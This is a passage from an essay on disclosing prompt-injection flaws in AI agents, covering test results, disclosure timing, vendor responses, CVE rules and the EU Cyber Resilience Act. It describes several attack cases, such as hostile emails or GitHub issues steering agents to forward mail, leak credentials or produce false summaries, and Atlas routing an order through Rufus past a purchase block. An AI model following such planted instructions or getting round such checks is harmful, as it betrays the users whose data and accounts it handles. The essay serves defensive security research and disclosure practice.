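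| Adaptive attacker, up to 200 tries | Succeeds on try 2 | Succeeds on try 64 |
| Harmless emails handled correctly | 196 of 200 | 187 of 200 |

A vendor that ran only the first test would close the report. The fix has clearly helped with email, although a result of 0 in 50 is still consistent with a true rate of almost 6%. It has barely helped with invitations, which suggests that the detector doesn't check them. That should be easy to correct. The false summaries are harder to fix because the agent takes no unusual action that a detector could catch. The assistant also mishandles nine more harmless emails in every 200, which a busy bookkeeper would notice within days.

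The adaptive result needs the most caution because sixty-four tries is a single observation, and another attacker might need ten or three hundred. Several attackers should each start from scratch, and the vendor should report both how many succeeded within the budget and the average number of tries. Requiring more tries does little to protect Dana if the attacker makes them on a private account, as Zenity Labs did with Comet.

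All these results go out of date when the vendor replaces the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, ten weeks before Fable 5.2, and OpenAI moved from *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) to GPT-6.2 in under six weeks. Results also depend on the model's settings. In the competition's follow-up, the saved attacks worked on Moonshot's Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking on and 35% with it off, so a vendor that turns thinking off to save money may weaken a fix without changing the fix itself.

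The vendor should therefore save every reported attack and run the whole set before each release, as software companies do with tests for old bugs. The set becomes less useful over time, because developers train new models on known attacks. Once every model passes, the set can still reveal when a fix has stopped working, but the vendor needs new attacks to find out whether the agent has become harder to steer.

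## When to publish, and what to do if the vendor is slow or declines

After reporting a flaw, a researcher has to decide when to publish it. With an ordinary program, publication prompts users to install the patch. Customers can't patch a hosted agent, so publication helps them only if they can protect themselves in some other way. Dana's employer, for example, could disconnect her mailbox or stop the assistant from sending mail. If no setting helped, the employer could protect itself only by no longer using the product, and publication would also have given thieves the method.

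Most researchers start from the 90-day window. If they announce the deadline in the first report, the vendor has time to plan and can't put the repair off forever. Waiting longer makes sense when the vendor is working on a specific repair and has set a date for it, or when a first patch fails, as Comet's file block did.

Publishing before day 90 is reasonable if the vendor has fixed the flaw and the researcher has tested the fix. With installed software, researchers often wait a few more weeks so that users can update, and Google's Project Zero normally allows 30 days. Customers of a hosted agent have nothing to install, so waiting longer does little for them once variants of the attack have also failed against the fix.

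The hardest choice is whether to publish while the attack still works, a version of the old argument over full disclosure. One compromise is to name the product, the harm and any protective setting first, and to describe the method after the fix. Project Zero has tried a similar approach since July 2025, naming the vendor and product within about a week of each report and leaving out the technical details. Withholding the method works less well for agents, because an experienced attacker can work out most of what to try from a notice that a hostile email can make Dana's assistant forward her mail.

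### An unanswered report at Cline

Cline, the maker of one of the coding agents in Adversa AI's survey, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports filed on its public GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report could steer this agent, and that an attacker could then reach the credentials Cline used to release its software. He told Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and sent reminders, but got no answer. He published on 9 February, after 39 days, and Cline removed the vulnerable process the same day.

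On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. This version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. Cline had tried to revoke the exposed credentials after Khan's post but left a working one in place.

The best argument against what Khan did is that the malicious release came eight days after his post. But more than five weeks of private messages had achieved nothing, and the process was removed within a day of publication. The attacker also may not have learned of the flaw from the post, since anyone could have found it in the weeks before. A researcher who gets no reply can try a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, or ask publicly for a security contact without saying why. If credentials may have leaked, the researcher should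 also ask the vendor to confirm that the old ones no longer work, because an attacker who already has them could still use them after the flaw is removed.

### A retailer that nobody can identify

Rein Security waited much longer and said less. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein found a series of flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant on 12 March 2026 and reported them the next day. The attack began with outside web content that the assistant read when it compared products. Rein says the attack ended with the researchers' code running on the systems behind the assistant. Rein published on 16 July, 125 days after the report, and said the retailer still hadn't fixed the flaws.

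Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. Rein's researchers say they modified no production systems and saw no data from other users' sessions, but a company might still object to outsiders running code on its servers. Without the name, shoppers can't avoid the assistant, and the retailer faces little public pressure. No one can ask the retailer for its side either, so Rein is the only source for the account.

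Publishing the report did almost nothing for the retailer's own customers, but it may still help other companies with similar assistants. Rein found that the retailer filtered its chat box more strictly than its ordinary search field, although both led to the same agent. Other retailers can check for that mistake without knowing who made it.

### Two coding tools still open

On 29 October 2026 Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. These browsers let an agent preview a web page it is building. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) explains that each vendor had loosened a normal browser rule to make previewing convenient. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a developer who opened a local page from a hostile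 project could expose other files on the computer, including login keys. Codex and VS Code had no fix when Forever Security published the flaws.

The vendors' answers to the reports differed:

- Anthropic declined a report that Forever filed on 23 July, but accepted one that the security firm Noma filed a day later.
- Microsoft declined Forever's report.
- OpenAI hadn't replied to a report of 27 July.

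Anthropic and Microsoft pointed to Workspace Trust, a prompt where developers confirm that they trust a project before they work in it. This is a serious argument because a software project can contain programs that run when a developer builds it, so someone who trusts a stranger's project has already taken a large risk. But Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Zorz that a coding tool is unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic's finding that users approve the great majority of Claude Code's permission prompts supports Weizman. The prompt also doesn't include a warning that a page in the project may be able to read files outside the project.

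Anthropic's two decisions are hard to reconcile if both reports described the same flaw. Noma may have shown a different consequence, or a different person may have read its report. Either way, a researcher whose report the vendor declines has good reason to ask for a second review.

Forever kept to the usual window, waiting at least 94 days for OpenAI and 98 for Anthropic. There was also good reason to warn developers, because they could protect themselves by not opening pages from unfamiliar projects in these tools. The amount of detail is harder to justify. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes the report partly an advertisement, but also that readers can follow the report's technical account. Claude Desktop and VS Code had much the same flaw, so explaining it in Claude Desktop also helped anyone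 who wanted to attack VS Code.

### When rival products share a weakness

Many agent flaws affect several products because rival companies build similar agents. In August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on different AI tools. By the middle of the month, he had covered ten, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Google's Jules (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). In June 2026, the security firm LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

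A researcher who waits for every vendor to fix a flaw may wait a long time. If each of five vendors has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all five finish in time is 33% (0.8⁵). But if the researcher publishes when the first vendor finishes, attackers can try the method on the other four. The best compromise is usually to set one publication date for all the vendors and tell them on the same day. The researcher can extend it once for a vendor that is close to finishing.

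Forever's earlier BragJack research had a better outcome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that a single malicious browser extension could take over AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. The malicious extension gave the assistants instructions directly, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reported on 20 September that Google and Microsoft had released patches, each with a CVE number, and that the research had earned more than $20,000 in bounties. The vendors could repair a specific flaw in how the browser let extensions reach the assistant.

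### How five companies answered Zenity

The browser attacks that Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026 had no such obvious fix, because they used agents' ordinary abilities to read pages and act on signed-in websites. Calcalist reports that Zenity told all five vendors before publishing, and that some issued fixes while others argued the behaviour was intended.

| Company | Response | Position in August 2026 |
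|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed one report as "Informative" and ruled the other ineligible for its disclosure programme | Unfixed |
| Google | No individual reply in the press reports | Had a block on local services, which Zenity bypassed |
| Microsoft | No individual reply in the press reports | Had a block on local services, which Zenity bypassed |
| OpenAI | Acknowledged the risk | No patch; Atlas due to close on 9 August |
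| Perplexity | Patched file access, made confirmations stricter and added controls | Zenity had bypassed the file block twice |

It isn't clear which companies called the behaviour intended, because neither Calcalist nor Notebookcheck names them. Anthropic came closest in its answer, but it didn't make the same claim. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, labels a report "informative" if it has useful information but doesn't call for immediate action. An ineligible report falls outside the programme's rules, but it may still describe something dangerous.

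Zenity Labs filed its first report with Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and a second, about account takeover, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne closed the second as a duplicate the next day. Anthropic gave both of its answers on 27 January. Zenity then waited more than six months to publish. If Anthropic wasn't preparing a fix in response, waiting didn't protect Anthropic's customers, and it kept them from deciding to limit the agent themselves. The delay may have had more to do with the date of the conference than with a fix.

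OpenAI took 37 days to answer a report of 11 January. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* recounts that OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and described resistance to such attacks as an active area of work. Zenity says there is no patch because the flaw is part of the design of an agent whose job is to read content and act on it. Its article nevertheless describes in detail how the researchers got past Atlas's protections. OpenAI was about to shut Atlas down, so delaying publication by four days would have spared the browser's remaining users the added risk, with almost no drawback except less publicity for Zenity.

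The Atlas research also involved Amazon, which is missing from the list. In one attack, Atlas filled the victim's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address, but ordinary code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. Atlas then got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. Zenity's timeline mentions a report to OpenAI but none to Amazon. Amazon could have helped, for example by asking the customer to confirm, outside the chat, an order to a new address.

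### The reasons for a refusal

OpenAI and Google treat prompt injection as a continuing problem that they can make less common. Parker calls it an "open challenge" and says Google's layers of defence in Chrome aim to make attacks difficult and costly. On this view, blocking the email in one researcher's report achieves little, and engineers could do more good by training the next model or limiting what the agent can reach.

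Vendors also have to protect the features that people chose the product for. Even Bargury has described some of the dangerous abilities as design choices rather than vulnerabilities, which is close to what vendors say when they decline to fix them. Bargury and these vendors disagree about whether the choices are acceptable.

If a vendor calls the behaviour intended, though, it has little reason to ask for secrecy. It should document the behaviour and let the researcher describe it, because customers can't accept a risk they don't know about. Some programmes restrict this. Anthropic's rules, for example, require written permission before a researcher tells any third party about a flaw. A researcher whose report is declined should therefore ask for permission to publish when replying to the vendor. Someone who publishes without it may lose the programme's legal protection as well as the bounty.

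Zenity Labs had met the same argument a year earlier, after its August 2025 research on business agents. It said that OpenAI and Microsoft had issued patches, while other vendors had described the behaviour as intended.

Vendors sometimes decline a report because of how the researcher presents the evidence. In October 2025 Ox Security told the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf that their products contained outdated browser code with known flaws. According to BeyondMachines' *Security researchers report critical security flaws in Cursor and Windsurf IDEs*, Windsurf didn't respond, and Cursor said that "self-DOS", in which users crash their own program, was out of scope. Cursor was responding to the crash Ox had demonstrated. A safe demonstration of what else the old code allowed might have got a different answer.

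A vendor can also close a report as resolved while the underlying problem remains open. On 21 May 2026, Manifold told Anthropic about the forged clicks in Claude's extension. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). Manifold said the flaws remained exploitable in the eight versions released since its report, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). Anthropic also said the underlying problem was still open.

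Manifold published no more than 60 days after its report. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) counts Manifold's attack among four on AI agents that became public within about ten days that July. Publishing before day 90 seems defensible when the vendor has marked the report "resolved", because customers may reasonably take that to mean they are safe. Before publishing, the researcher should still ask whether a fix is coming and offer a short extension if the vendor can name a date.

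### Retiring Claude Dispatch

A vendor that can't make a feature safe can remove it. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which could run commands on their computer. Forever found that a malicious browser extension with control of Anthropic's website could send those commands in the user's name. The commands could even run on a different computer, such as a work laptop signed in to the same personal account.

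According to Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, Forever reported this vulnerability on 14 May 2026, and Anthropic accepted it as valid. Anthropic said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Forever published on 4 November, 174 days after the report, and still described the feature as "being retired".

Removing the feature is more dependable than training the model to refuse, because an extension can't send commands through a channel that no longer exists. But removal also takes the feature away from every user, including those with no malicious extension, which may be why Anthropic took months to do it. The attack needed an extension the victim had already installed, and such an extension can do serious harm without Dispatch. Still, people who used Dispatch during those months didn't know about the extra risk. Anthropic could have turned Dispatch off by default in the meantime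 and let people who depended on it turn it back on.

Weizman argues that retiring one feature leaves the same design in others. Claude Code's Remote Control and Cowork sessions also let a web page direct an agent on the user's computer, and Weizman says the same attack works through them. Anthropic's side isn't public, and Forever sells protection against this danger. If Weizman is right, the more lasting fix would be for the computer to require an approval that the browser can't click, at least for commands that install software.

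### Ninety days in 2026

AI has weakened the case both for long secrecy and for early publication. The longer a flaw stays open, the more likely somebody else is to find it. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding it each month, they have a 14% chance over three months. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%. Independent discovery does happen. Forever and Noma reported to Anthropic a day apart. The tests for the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, run in late January and early February 2026, also produced a successful attack on Atlas, within weeks of Zenity's report to OpenAI.

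Exploitation after publication can be fast too. Attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026). Both changes are reasons to repair flaws faster, but not to publish sooner regardless of whether a repair is ready.

In practice, the 90-day custom seems to have survived 2026, with many exceptions:

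| Case | Days from report to publication | State at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 39 | Unfixed |
| Claude in Chrome, Manifold | 60 at most | Closed, but still exploitable according to Manifold |
| Coding-tool browsers | 94 (OpenAI), 98 (Anthropic) | Two of five products unfixed |
| Salesforce, SalesBleed | 115 | Fixed |
| Retailer's assistant, Rein | 125 | Unfixed |
| Microsoft, ReLeak | Up to 127 | Fixed |
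| Comet, local files | 132 | Fixed |
| Claude Dispatch | 174 | Due for removal |
| Atlas, Zenity | 206 | Unfixed |
| Claude in Chrome, Zenity | Up to 221 | Unfixed |

These cases aren't a random sample, and famous ones may take longer than most. Still, only two researchers published before day 90, one after getting no reply and the other after the vendor had closed the reports. The two longest waits ended without a fix.

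*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's October plan for fixing flaws that AI finds. The plan has five stages and draws on experience with the programming language PHP. The maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first. This suits open-source projects, where several companies may need to prepare the same patch. Fewer people need to coordinate when the flaw is in a hosted agent, and the vendor can often switch off a dangerous feature on the first day while it works on a better repair.

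### Choosing a date

For a report on Dana's assistant, the researcher could use the following as a starting point. The periods are judgements based on these cases and on Project Zero's practice, which includes a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers already exploit.

| Situation | First step | When to publish | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor responds | Agree on a date and on who will test the fix | After a successful retest, or on day 90; extend for a specific repair with a date | The full account if the fix holds |
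| The vendor is silent | Try another contact, then a coordinator by about day 30 | Day 90, with a final warning a week before | The harm and the settings that reduce it; hold back the method while it works |
| The vendor declines | Ask for the reason and for permission to publish; send new evidence if the vendor has misunderstood | Soon after the final answer, if the terms allow | The agent's risky powers, the vendor's reason and what customers can limit |
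| Several vendors have the flaw | Tell them all on the same day and propose one date | On that date, with at most one short extension | The shared weakness; leave out details that expose an unfixed product |
| Attackers are already using it | Tell the vendor at once and ask it to switch off the feature | A warning within seven days, sooner if customers can protect themselves | Signs of an attack and protective settings; the method only after a fix |

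## What to publish: advisories, CVE numbers and silent fixes

A researcher can publish a description of the attack, but only the vendor knows for certain which versions are affected, which version contains the fix and whether its logs show any victims. Vendors of AI agents often change the product, pay the researcher and announce nothing, which is known as a silent fix.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak their owners' credentials. Guan found it in Anthropic's agent, then worked with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University to test it on Google's and GitHub's. In the post, which ThreatCluster republished as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan named the attack after "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct hijacked computers.

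All three agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when somebody proposes a code change, files a problem report or comments on one. On a public project, any stranger can do these things. The agents read the stranger's text, could run commands, and ran in an environment that held the project's access keys. The attacker didn't need an outside server to receive the keys, because the agents put them in a public comment, a job log or a proposed code change on GitHub.

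Anthropic's and Google's agents started work without anyone's approval. With GitHub's Copilot Agent, a project member first had to assign the stranger's report to the agent, but the page didn't show the hidden instructions. GitHub also had the most defences. It filtered credentials out of the agent's commands, scanned the agent's work for secrets and put a firewall around it. Guan got past all three. The firewall didn't stop the attack because it had to let the agent send code to GitHub.

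Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, according to The Next Web. After Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November. It blocked the one command that Guan's demonstration had used to find the keys, added a warning to the documentation, and said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan says other commands can find the same keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* therefore reports that the attack still works in principle, although Guan didn't attempt a full bypass.

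Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each task. These instructions are a soft guardrail, and the agent kept the same tools.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to stop this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid $500 in March 2026. It said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

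None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

### Who needed the notice

A team that uses an agent in GitHub Actions can run the latest version or pin a particular one, which the job then uses until somebody changes it. Pinning is a sensible precaution. A team that had pinned the previous version of Cline's tool, for example, would not have received the malicious release of February 2026.

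But a pinned version doesn't receive silent fixes. Suppose the company that makes Dana's assistant pinned Anthropic's review agent in September 2025. In May 2026 its copy still allows the command that Anthropic blocked, and nobody there has a reason to reread the documentation of a tool that seems to work. The company's security scanner has no CVE number or advisory to match against the tool.

Teams on the latest version received the fix, but they needed a notice too, because a key stolen before the fix keeps working until its owner replaces it. Guan advised Copilot users to look for hidden text in the reports they had already assigned to the agent. Most affected customers presumably don't read Guan's blog, but GitHub could have given all of them that advice.

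The number of teams at risk is unknown and may have been fairly small for Anthropic's agent. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs that run on a stranger's proposed changes, so the attack worked only on projects that had loosened this setting. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't say how many.

A vendor might be justified in keeping quiet about a weak fix while it works on a better one, because attackers who read that it blocked one command may try another. But Guan's post ended any benefit of silence on 15 April. From then on, attackers could read about the flaw, while many customers still had no warning from the vendor.

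### The same kind of agent, with CVE numbers

The security firm Novee presented similar attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that one hostile GitHub issue could start an attack on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or OpenAI's Codex. Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own projects, running the default configurations. Two of the three findings led to CVE numbers:

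| Agent and finder | What the vendor changed | Notice from the vendor | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, Guan | Blocked one command | Warning in the documentation | None |
| Gemini CLI Action, Guan | Added instructions to the system prompt | None | None |
| Copilot Agent, Guan | No specific fix announced | None | None |
| Claude Code, Novee | Several patches, with the numbered flaw fixed in version 2.1.163 | Advisory in June | CVE-2026-54316 |
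| Gemini CLI, Novee | Stopped trusting project folders automatically, in version 0.39.1 | Advisory on 24 April | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Codex, Novee | Separated the stages of its own automated jobs | Warning in the documentation | None |

Underhill describes an attack on Claude Code that ran commands and stole credentials. The official record, CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), covers a narrower flaw, which let Claude Code open any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. An attacker could publish files there and use the site's download counts to receive stolen data. The record lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 up to the fix, and rates the flaw 6.0, or medium severity. It mentions injected text only as a requirement for exploiting the flaw.

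The CVE number therefore identifies a badly written allowlist, which Anthropic could correct, and not the model's tendency to follow instructions from strangers. The flaw is similar to those in Microsoft's and Salesforce's agents, which let data out through approved sites.

Google's CVE record also leaves out one of the two problems covered in its advisory. Google published the advisory, which OSV reproduces in *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), on 24 April. The first problem was that Gemini CLI trusted configuration files in any project it opened during an automated job. The second was that, in a mode that approves every action, it ignored the user's list of permitted commands, so injected text could make it run others. CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only an attack through a configuration file. Readers of the record won't learn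 about the prompt injection unless they follow its link to the advisory.

The advisory had no CVE number when The Hacker News (2026) covered it, even though Google had given the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. The CVE record appeared on 24 June, 61 days after the advisory. Until then, the flaw had an identifier from GitHub's advisory database, which many scanners also read. A CVE number is more widely recognised, but a vendor that publishes a proper advisory has already done much of what is needed to alert users.

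OpenAI's case had no CVE number. Novee found that an instruction file for Codex could carry an attacker's text from one stage of an automated job to the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted. Thai Red Cross Society's *Claude Code และ Gemini CLI มีช่องโหว่ที่ทำให้ GitHub Issue สามารถเข้าถึงความลับของ CI Workflow ได้* (2026) reports that OpenAI regarded its sandbox as working correctly and released no new version of the product.

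That bulletin shows what the numbers are for. A charity in Bangkok could tell its readers which versions of Claude Code and Gemini CLI to install. It had no Codex version to recommend, even though Underhill reports that companies with similar multi-stage jobs may still be vulnerable.

### What made the difference

Part of the answer is that Novee's first two findings included specific mistakes in ordinary code, so Anthropic could list the affected versions. A fix that adds a paragraph to the system prompt is much harder to describe this way, because it only makes the agent somewhat less likely to obey a stranger.

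This doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic's response to Guan was also a code change, made to software that customers run at a version they choose. An advisory could have named the versions that didn't yet block the command. A flaw that involves prompt injection can also get a CVE number. Cursor's coding agent got CVE-2026-26268 in February 2026 for a flaw in which injected text led the agent to run an attacker's code.

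The two Gemini findings are the most revealing comparison because they involve the same vendor and product and became public nine days apart. Google handled Guan's by adjusting the prompt, which required nothing from customers. Its fix for the other finding broke some automated jobs until their owners changed the settings. Google had to tell customers, who would otherwise have found out when their jobs failed. Vendors may be quicker to publish when a fix breaks something than when it only leaves people exposed, although two findings can't establish a pattern.

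Publicity and timing may have mattered too. Novee had found ways into the vendors' own projects and was due to give a conference talk. Neither company has explained why it treated the reports differently.

### What qualifies for a number

The CVE rules already answer many questions about disclosing flaws in AI agents, although The Next Web attributes the silence over Comment and Control to the lack of an established framework. Some questions do lack one, such as how to score an attack that works one time in ten. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An agent that gives its owner's keys to a stranger fits this definition, but a model that can only be talked into a silly answer doesn't, because the rules require a security impact.

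Under the CVE rules, an organisation that assigns CVE numbers should assign one when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within its remit. It should also publish the flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Guan's findings appear to have met these conditions by 15 April at the latest. But "should" in these rules is only a recommendation, so a vendor can decline without breaking them.

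The best argument against a number for Anthropic's review agent is about settings. Since August 2026 the rules have included more detailed guidance on unsafe defaults:

- A default that is surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable should count as a vulnerability.
- A default that is consistently well documented and widely known need not count.
- A well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not count.

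By default, GitHub does not give strangers' pull requests access to a project's secrets, so Anthropic could blame any project that had changed this setting. But Anthropic itself had scored the finding as critical, and the CVE rules advise the organisations that assign CVE numbers to agree when a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability.

A warning in the documentation helps the customers who read it, but under this guidance it also makes the next report easier to refuse, because the vendor can say the behaviour is well known. A researcher should therefore save a dated copy of the documentation before reporting a risky default.

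In most cases the vendor decides first whether to assign a CVE number, under the right of first refusal. GitHub assigned the number for Claude Code, and Google assigned its own. Under the rules, an organisation that can't decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning a number. Two changes in August strengthened the researcher's position. If a vendor agrees that an unpublished flaw is a vulnerability but doesn't want to number it, the researcher no longer has to go through the formal dispute process. A numbering organisation must also accept requests without terms that restrict disclosure. If it accepts them only through a bounty with a secrecy clause, for example, it loses its right of first refusal and the researcher can request a number elsewhere.

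### Hosted agents that customers can't patch

The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* included a test of whether customers could install or control the affected software. Flaws that existed only in an online service generally got no CVE number, since the numbers mainly helped people find out what to patch.

Under the current rules, a numbering organisation must not refuse to assign a CVE number solely because a product is a cloud service or solely because it is AI. If every product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", so that security teams know they have no update to install. Such a record can identify the affected product by dates instead of version numbers.

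In practice, whether a flaw gets a CVE number still depends a lot on the vendor. Microsoft assigned numbers to EchoLeak and ShareLeak, while Salesforce's PipeLeak and SalesBleed got none. If a vendor fixes its own servers before the flaw becomes public and decides that customers don't need to act, the rules put little pressure on it to publish. That is reasonable for a bug nobody could have exploited, but not for an agent that may have been sending out customers' mail for months, because those customers need to know what may have leaked.

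Flaws in products that were never publicly available shouldn't get CVE numbers, so a flaw in an agent that a company builds only for its own staff won't get one, however serious it is.

### One CVE number in eight incidents

OWASP lists eight incidents involving AI systems for early 2026, only one of which had a CVE number. A security team that watched only for new CVE numbers would have missed the other seven.

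The lack of a CVE number for seven of the eight incidents doesn't show that vendors wrongly withheld numbers, because a CVE number identifies a flaw in a product and an incident can happen without a qualifying flaw. For example, a thief may use a stolen password, or an employee may give an agent too much access. Eight incidents are also too few to estimate how often such incidents get a number. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, and incidents that reach a public list are not a random sample.

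A better measure would start with confirmed flaws. *BadVibes* (2026), the slides from a Black Hat Asia talk, counts command injections, a long-established kind of code flaw, in coding agents. It lists one CVE number each for three smaller agents, Roo Code, Cline and Crush. In Cursor and the big vendors' agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Amazon's Kiro and Microsoft's Copilot for VS Code), only two of 15 reported flaws had CVE numbers, both for Claude Code. The novelty of prompt injection can't explain why the other 13 had none, because the CVE Program has numbered command injections for decades. Some may have received numbers later, as Novee's Gemini finding did, and the vendors may have disputed others.

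### Flaws that attackers already use: the EU's reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, starting on 11 September 2026. Most of the Act's other requirements apply 15 months later. The reports go through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national incident response team responsible for the manufacturer.

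| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the attack, with any steps that users can take |
| 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | A final report on the severity, the impact and the measure |

The Act covers products with digital elements, including software, that a company makes available on the EU market in the course of business, wherever the company is based. The reporting duty also applies to products that were already on sale. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the Comet browser are programs that people install, so they appear to be covered. A service that exists only as a website generally isn't, but the Act covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without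 it. Dana's assistant might therefore fall outside the Act while it is only a page in her browser, but once the vendor offers a desktop app, the Act might cover the assistant and the servers it relies on.

Whether an injection flaw qualifies is less clear, but the wording favours reporting. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It doesn't require a CVE number, a coding error or a possible patch. "Susceptibility" is a good description of a model that follows strangers' instructions. A vendor could reply that every language model has this susceptibility and that it can't file a report each time one follows instructions in a malicious email. A workable reading would be to report each distinct route to harm, such as an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward bank details, and to treat reworded versions of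 the same attack as one flaw.

The manufacturer must also have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's test on their own accounts doesn't start the reporting deadline. CISA had recorded no exploitation of either of Novee's flaws with CVE numbers when their records were published, and on that evidence neither would have required a report.

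The Act separately requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security. The first two deadlines are the same, and a final report is due within a month of the second notification. The malicious Cline release is the sort of incident this duty covers, but it happened seven months before the duty's start date.

The deadline for the final report runs from the day a corrective or mitigating measure is available. If a vendor never finds one for a prompt injection vulnerability, that deadline never arrives, but the first two reports are still due.

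These reports aren't public advisories. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and any steps they can take. This duty may be the most valuable part of the Act for customers of a hosted agent, because it applies whether or not the vendor wants to assign a CVE number.

### What an advisory should contain

Google's Gemini CLI advisory is a useful starting point. It lists the affected and fixed versions and explains who is at risk and how customers can change their settings. It also tells teams that have pinned a version to upgrade and check their configuration. It is less good at explaining the remaining risk. It refers users who process text from strangers to a separate guide, and it doesn't state whether anyone had exploited the flaw or how a customer could check.

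The following advisory is for an invented product, Larkmail Assistant, with a flaw like the one in Dana's assistant:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Larkmail Assistant could forward private mail after reading a hostile email |
| Identifier | CVE-1900-0412 |
| Published | 12 October 2026. We will list any later changes here. |
| Affected | Web version: all accounts, 2 March to 6 October 2026. Desktop app: versions 3.0 to 3.8.1. |
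| Fixed | Web version: on 6 October. Desktop app: in version 3.8.2. If your company has pinned an older version, you will not receive the fix until you change the pin. |
| What could happen | A stranger could send you an email with hidden instructions. If you then asked the assistant to summarise your new mail, it could search your mailbox and forward what it found. You did not have to open the email. |
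| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score 7.1 (high). The attack worked in 35 of 50 tests with default settings. |
| What we changed | The assistant can now send mail only to addresses you have approved. Ordinary code enforces this limit. We also trained the model to resist hidden instructions. |
| What the fix does not cover | The model can still follow instructions hidden in an email. In our tests, a hostile email produced a false summary in 17 of 50 attempts. The assistant could also still send private mail to an approved address that a criminal has taken over. |
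| What you should do | Update the desktop app. Remove approved addresses you do not need. Search your sent mail since 2 March for messages you do not recognise, and change any password they contain. Confirm new bank details by phone, on a number you already had. |
| Known attacks | We found none in our web logs, which go back to 1 May. We do not hold logs for the desktop app, so we cannot rule out attacks there or before that date. |
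| Timeline and credit | An outside researcher reported this on 14 July and confirmed the fix on 8 October. |

The identifier begins with 1900 because the CVE Program reserves that prefix for examples. In a real record, this flaw wouldn't carry the hosted-service tag, since it also affects an app that customers install.

A vendor may be reluctant to include the line on what the fix doesn't cover, because it sounds like admitting that the product is unsafe. Attackers will learn little from it, since they already assume that language models can be steered. Dana learns that she shouldn't pay a new account based only on what the assistant tells her. If she had read only that the vendor had fixed the flaw, she might well have done so. If another researcher later gets a false summary, the vendor can point to the line to show that it never claimed to have solved the whole problem.

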